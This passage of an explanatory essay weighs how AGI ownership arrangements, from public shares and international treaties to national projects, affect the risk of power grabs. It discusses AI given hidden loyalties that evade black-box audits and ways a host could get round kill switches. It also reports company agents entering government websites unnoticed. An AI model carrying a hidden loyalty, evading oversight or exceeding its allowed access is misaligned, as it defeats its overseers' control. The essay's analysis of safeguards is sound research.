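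Events have supported part of this argument. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, only selected investors could buy shares in Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX or xAI. Anthropic and SpaceX have since sold shares to the public, and OpenAI has filed to do the same. No treaty for a joint AGI project has come close to completion in that time.

### Would shareholders control anything?

Anthropic's stock market listing gave public investors income but little power. The founders can outvote all of them combined on general matters, and a trust chooses most of the directors. If a foreign government's investment fund bought a fifth of the Class A shares, it might spend up to $300 billion and would get about 10 percent of the votes on general matters.

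Bostrom's own example has a similar problem. He imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If the special shares made up just 1 percent of the total and all the others were ordinary, their holders would have

1,000/(1,000 + 99) ≈ 91 percent

of the votes. He says the numbers are only for illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But founders who already control a company have little reason to give that control up, and his claim to be realistic partly rests on asking so little of them.

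People without savings would own nothing directly. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under an American government project. He compares inequality under the two arrangements using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. By this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal. Taxes on the company's profits, and shares that charities or governments bought for poor people, could reduce the inequality further.

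The comparison works for income but not necessarily for votes. Suppose seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the rest are as unequal as the world's shareholdings. With 0.91 for those, the index for votes is

1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.96

which is the same as for the national project. The index also doesn't show who gains. A poor American would have a stake in the national project but probably none in the company, while a wealthy person in Singapore would be in the opposite position. And Bostrom rightly adds that Americans might not keep democratic control of a national project.

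### If the host breaks the agreement

A jointly owned data centre is still located in one country, and that country's police can enter it regardless of any treaty or shareholding. The host government could keep the computers running, copy the model weights and cut off its partners' access.

Under CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France, officials from either country need permission to enter its buildings. Neither host would gain much by breaking these agreements, because it couldn't do much with a particle accelerator on its own. Any country hosting a shared frontier AI project would be more tempted to break such an agreement. A small country might be less able to exploit the model's weights, but also less able to resist a powerful neighbour that wanted them. Intelsat had much less of this problem, since its satellites were in orbit and members could own their ground stations.

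Forethought's treaty would put half the computing power outside the United States and give the leader of each founding country a switch to turn off the data centres. It would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. However, the computers have to decrypt a model to run it. American officials who planned to break the treaty could try to copy the weights at that moment and run the copy on chips that the switches wouldn't affect.

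Bostrom instead suggests a switch that stops the data centres unless they keep receiving approval. Suppose nine countries each have a secret key for sending messages, and the computers need fresh messages from at least four of them. The project would shut down if six countries, or two-thirds, stopped sending, but no smaller group could stop it. This is harder to evade than an off switch, because the host can't defeat it just by blocking a signal. But the host's engineers would have years of physical access to the machines and could use that time to look for a way round it.

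Allies in Belfield's partnership would have fewer safeguards, since the weights and computers would be in America under American guard. After a break with the United States, an ally that relied on an online service could lose access to the model within minutes. An ally with a licensed copy of the weights could keep running that version on its own chips, though it wouldn't get the next one. But giving out copies would also make the weights easier to steal.

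On the forum LessWrong, eva b uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with a superpower in the hope that it will still respect its partners' independence once it is overwhelmingly strong. Belfield's allies would be making that bet unless they had kept something America still needed.

Shareholders might be able to go to court, and American law requires compensation if the government takes their property. But compensation would give them money rather than control of AGI, and a government can take control of a company without taking its shares. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia chips from its territory. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

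China could respond because part of the production took place there. This supports Bostrom's idea of putting some of AGI Corp's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if America broke its promises. But a data centre that had only old weights, or depended on American engineers, would give them much less leverage than a factory would.

Governments can also freeze foreign investments to put pressure on their owners. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China would have to expect the same for its shares in AGI Corp during a crisis over Taiwan, which is when Bostrom would most want those shares to discourage conflict.

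### Could any of them form in time?

CERN took about eight years to get from a first proposal in 1949 to a working accelerator. Intelsat was faster, reaching its first agreement two years after the American law and putting its first satellite in orbit eight months later. But America already had the technology, negotiated with a small group, and left the hardest questions for a second round of talks that took more than two years. Forethought suggests drafting a treaty now, because a sudden scare about AI could make governments willing to sign one quickly.

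Belfield thinks his institutions may take years or decades to build. Even the pilot would have to wait for the next generation of chips, because other buyers have already ordered the current one, and each later stage would take another year or two. The bridge powers would need to agree on a site and a budget, and to catch up with companies that keep improving.

Open investment would be the quickest to begin, because anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in several frontier developers. But the protections against seizure would need laws or treaties, and American politicians would have to welcome large Chinese investments in a technology they consider vital to security. Those steps could take as long as negotiating a treaty like Intelsat's. Fast progress in AI would make them harder still. If regulation can't keep up, Bostrom expects government officials to become closely involved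 in the company's decisions, and he acknowledges that investors would then need extra safeguards.

A simpler arrangement could come sooner. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes deals in which allies quickly build data centres and in return get access to American models. An ally would have no vote on what the developer trained, but the chips would be on its soil and the developer would need its cooperation to use them.

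## Which arrangement makes an abuse of power most likely?

An ally that hosts data centres can resist an AI developer because the developer needs its cooperation. People have also restrained their own rulers by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing rebels marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and officials at the central bank refused to give him money. He fled after four days.

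Kapp's coup would have been much easier if machines under his command had been doing those people's jobs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could free heads of state and company executives from needing other people's cooperation. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

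Rulers also need people's taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects a similar effect if governments can rely on taxes from AI companies.

Executives also depend on their employees. In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, and employees who distrusted a chief executive could use the same threat against him. The threat would have little effect at a company where AI did the research.

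### Three routes to an abuse of power

Forethought describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. All three involve AI far more capable than today's, able to outdo the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

A leader, such as a president, could openly demand that the AI systems replacing civil servants put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. He has real authority over the civil service, so the demand might not sound outrageous. It is hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and in a war there would be little time to work it out. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, and in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain whoever is in power.

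Somebody could instead give AI a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while advancing one person's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers are the most likely to do this, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might notice. Systems with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the systems they help to build. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which auditors who examined models only from the outside detected few hidden loyalties, but checks of the training data worked reliably.

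A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, leaving everyone else without equally capable AI to hold them in check. Developers have good safety reasons to withhold a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. *Anthropic isn’t the end of man*, an opinion column in Mint, predicts that Washington will strictly control public access to future models of that kind. Such restrictions keep a model away from criminals, but they also increase the advantage of the people who still have it.

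As far as the public knows, nobody has tried to seize power by any of these routes. The argument rests mostly on hypothetical scenarios and on the history of ordinary coups. That history shows how much rulers have needed other people, but not whether AI could replace those people. The field is also small, and *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names only three organisations that do much of the work, one of them Forethought. Agreement among Forethought's papers therefore counts for less than agreement among independent groups would.

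*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power also has to explain why the existing means of correcting an abuse would fail. Those means depend partly on who owns the AI.

### Who could attempt it, and who could stop it?

| Arrangement | Who could attempt it | Who might notice | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | The chief executive or a few senior staff | Employees, the board, auditors, rival developers | The board, courts, the government |
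| Government project | The president, or the project's director | Project staff, inspectors, legislators with clearance | Congress, courts, officials who refuse orders |
| Public body | Its leaders, or a president who has captured the board | Staff, outside auditors, users of its models | Courts, the legislature, and the government if the leaders are to blame |
| International project | The host government, or the project's director | Partner governments and their staff | Partners that hold something the host needs |

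A chief executive controls the models but has no army, so he would probably rely on making the models secretly loyal to him or on having exclusive access to them. Researchers at rival companies have the skill to recognise tampering and a commercial reason to expose it. The board may be little help if the chief executive is also a controlling founder. The government can send in the police if it finds out in time.

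A president already commands the armed forces and can lawfully direct a government AI project, so he wouldn't need to hide anything in its models. He could also classify the evidence that Congress and the courts would need to stop him. The project's director could also try to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a national project gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then overthrows the president.

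A public body would separate the people who hold the model weights from the people who command the army, so a president would need its board's help to abuse the technology. This protection would disappear if the president could replace the board at will, and the courts might not prevent that at a new American agency.

In an international project, anyone planning an abuse would have to hide it from several governments. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The host country is the most worrying member because it could seize the data centres on its territory, and by then its partners might have nothing left to bargain with.

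### Would a state stop its own company?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case of exclusive access. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then rapidly led to superintelligence, the project could get so far ahead that it would in effect be a world government. Its leaders would decide what happened to everyone else, and nobody could force them to give up that power, though they might choose to.

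Forethought argues that a private company is the least likely project to end up in that position, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over once it becomes too powerful. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's output, and no country earns more than a quarter.

No higher authority can restrain a government project the way a government can restrain a company. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those steps are much more dangerous than sending officials into a company's offices. A coalition of governments would be even harder to restrain from outside, particularly if it included the countries that make the chips, though its members could restrain each other.

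The forum post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) reaches a similar ranking by estimating probabilities. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, because a company has to get past its own government. Routes involving a president, prime minister or dictator make up more than half of the total. The two of these that the post considers most likely are a dictatorship getting ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company.

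These figures combine gut feelings with the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises such seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk and calls for examining the assumptions behind them. The ranking is more useful than the numbers. But the post that gives these figures first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't independent support for Forethought's argument.

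If the first AGI project might become a world government, Forethought would rather it were led by a government than by a private company. It points out that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. A chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it, and become a dictator. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. And because the state can seize a company, it probably would, which would lead to a government project anyway, but one set up in a hurry and without other countries.

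Forethought therefore prefers a temporary arrangement run by several democracies. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding from there to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only 80. By this measure, avoiding a dictator matters far more than including every country, though billions of people would still be unrepresented. Forethought calls these conclusions weakly held and the note a work in progress. It also leaves open whether such a project would be desirable once other considerations are included.

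Its two claims are compatible, because a company may be less likely than a government to gain control of the world but more dangerous if it does.

### What if the state can't stop the company, or doesn't want to?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company could escape its government's control. The leading developers are only a few months apart today. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability. If a company is two months ahead and research becomes ten times faster, its lead is worth 20 months of progress at the old pace.

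By then, the police and the army might depend on that company's AI for protection against every threat, including the company itself. As Cotra puts it, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". A company could also keep its best systems private and use them to develop weapons that threaten the army.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, argues that this is unlikely unless progress is very fast, because the company's leaders and staff live within the government's reach. Officials could start monitoring laboratories long before they had a law to enforce, by visiting each one and asking to follow its progress. The post's author admits having no expertise in government or law.

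Limited computing power is another obstacle. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Most developers would have trouble expanding in secret, though Google could use its own data centres. Mint's columnist argues that runaway self-improvement would soon use up the available chips and power. That is a good reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but officials could also fall behind a slower acceleration.

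Governments are already behind AI companies in some respects. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so breakthroughs could catch governments unprepared. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

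Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises the September accord at the White House for leaving audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports. He also points out that OpenAI failed to notice when its agents got into US government websites, including the Commerce Department's. A government that relies on a company's reports will miss any agent activity the company fails to notice.

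Better monitoring would not prevent abuse if the president and the company were working together. The president could call off investigators and give the company contracts, and the company could give him systems no one else had. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, worry about a growing "fusion of public authority and private technological power", in which governments see and act through systems companies have built. The company would still be private, but it would have lost its strongest check, so Congress, courts, employees and rival developers would have to stop the abuse. A company can refuse to take part, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but the president needs only one company to agree.

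### One Western project or several?

If rival developers are an important check on abuses of power, merging them would be a serious loss. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this loss against the benefits of a merger.

Security is the best argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on them, probably with help from the intelligence agencies. Fewer criminals and hostile states could then steal its models. A merger would also stop Western companies from racing one another. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* adds that fewer developers means fewer chances for one of them to act recklessly or maliciously.

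But a single project would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more determined attacks. If it were very large, it could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. A single project would lose those incentives. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, since customers couldn't buy from a competitor.

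The merger would also make it easier for the president to get involved, since he has limited time to supervise five companies but could take a close interest in one project. And if the merged project's models had hidden loyalties, no other Western developer would have the expertise to find them.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. The numbers are invented. Suppose each of five developers has a leader with a 2 percent chance of trying to seize power, and other people stop nine attempts in ten. The chance that an attempt succeeds is about

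5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent

After a merger, only one leader might try to abuse his power. Suppose he also has a 2 percent chance of trying. The merger then reduces the danger if fewer than half of such attempts would succeed. If seven in ten would succeed because no rivals remain, the danger rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. It could rise further, since the top job at the only project would attract people who want that much power.

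Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 percent, lower than many researchers put it. Someone could reasonably prefer centralising if they think that danger is much greater and that only a single project would slow down, or if they believe separate companies can't keep their models from being stolen.

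One compromise is a central project that does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then shares its models with several companies that adapt them and compete for customers. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either design matters more than the number of projects.

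That is probably right, but a badly run merger would be harder to correct. Of these arrangements, a single project under one president's command makes an abuse of power most likely. The president would control both the strongest AI and the forces that could stop anyone else from misusing it. A secret alliance between a president and the leading company is almost as likely to lead to abuse, and it could happen without any change of ownership.

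### Safeguards under any owner

Developers can write and publish rules for how their models should behave. Forethought proposes that models obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or get around security. It would also ban governments from using AI for partisan purposes. The rules would have to work in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what the law requires. Armed forces may also object to systems that can refuse an order, although soldiers can refuse orders too, and their ability to do so is one of the main protections against a coup.

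Dividing authority would make the rules harder to evade. No one person should command enough military AI to take over the country, and large operations should need several officials' approval. If the armed forces bought AI from several independent developers, hidden loyalties built into one developer's AI wouldn't affect every system. Inside a laboratory, separate teams could control different stages of development, so a chief executive would need many people's help to tamper with a model.

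Audits have to cover the most senior people. *AI Integrity* (2026) singles out executives for scrutiny and predicts that criminal penalties will deter only some insiders. Testing a model from the outside can miss hidden loyalties, so auditors need access to the training data and code. They also need to be independent, which would be hardest at a single national project if only its own staff could understand its models.

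To prevent exclusive access, Cotra suggests making companies sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would verify that companies followed both rules. The first rule would have forced Anthropic to choose between selling Mythos and not using it. As a middle course for dangerous models, Forethought suggests sharing them with auditors, safety institutes and several branches of government, and monitoring how everyone uses them. Military systems would stay more restricted, and several public bodies would oversee them.

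Whistleblowers need a safe way to report an abuse and protection from retaliation. They also need to know what is happening, and they are less likely to know as AI takes over their work. Forethought therefore wants employees to keep some influence over development even when the company could replace them, and wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks the systems for help with a coup. For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse would require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it is serious enough to justify a halt, which would give overseers more time to act.

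A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because some couldn't be changed without another party's consent, and because many people would abuse power only if it were easy. Ownership affects how reliable this check is. A government can impose safeguards on a company and punish it for dropping them, but a president running the project would be in charge of most of the officials who enforce them. Congress would therefore have to write the safeguards into law before it funded the project, while it could still refuse the money.
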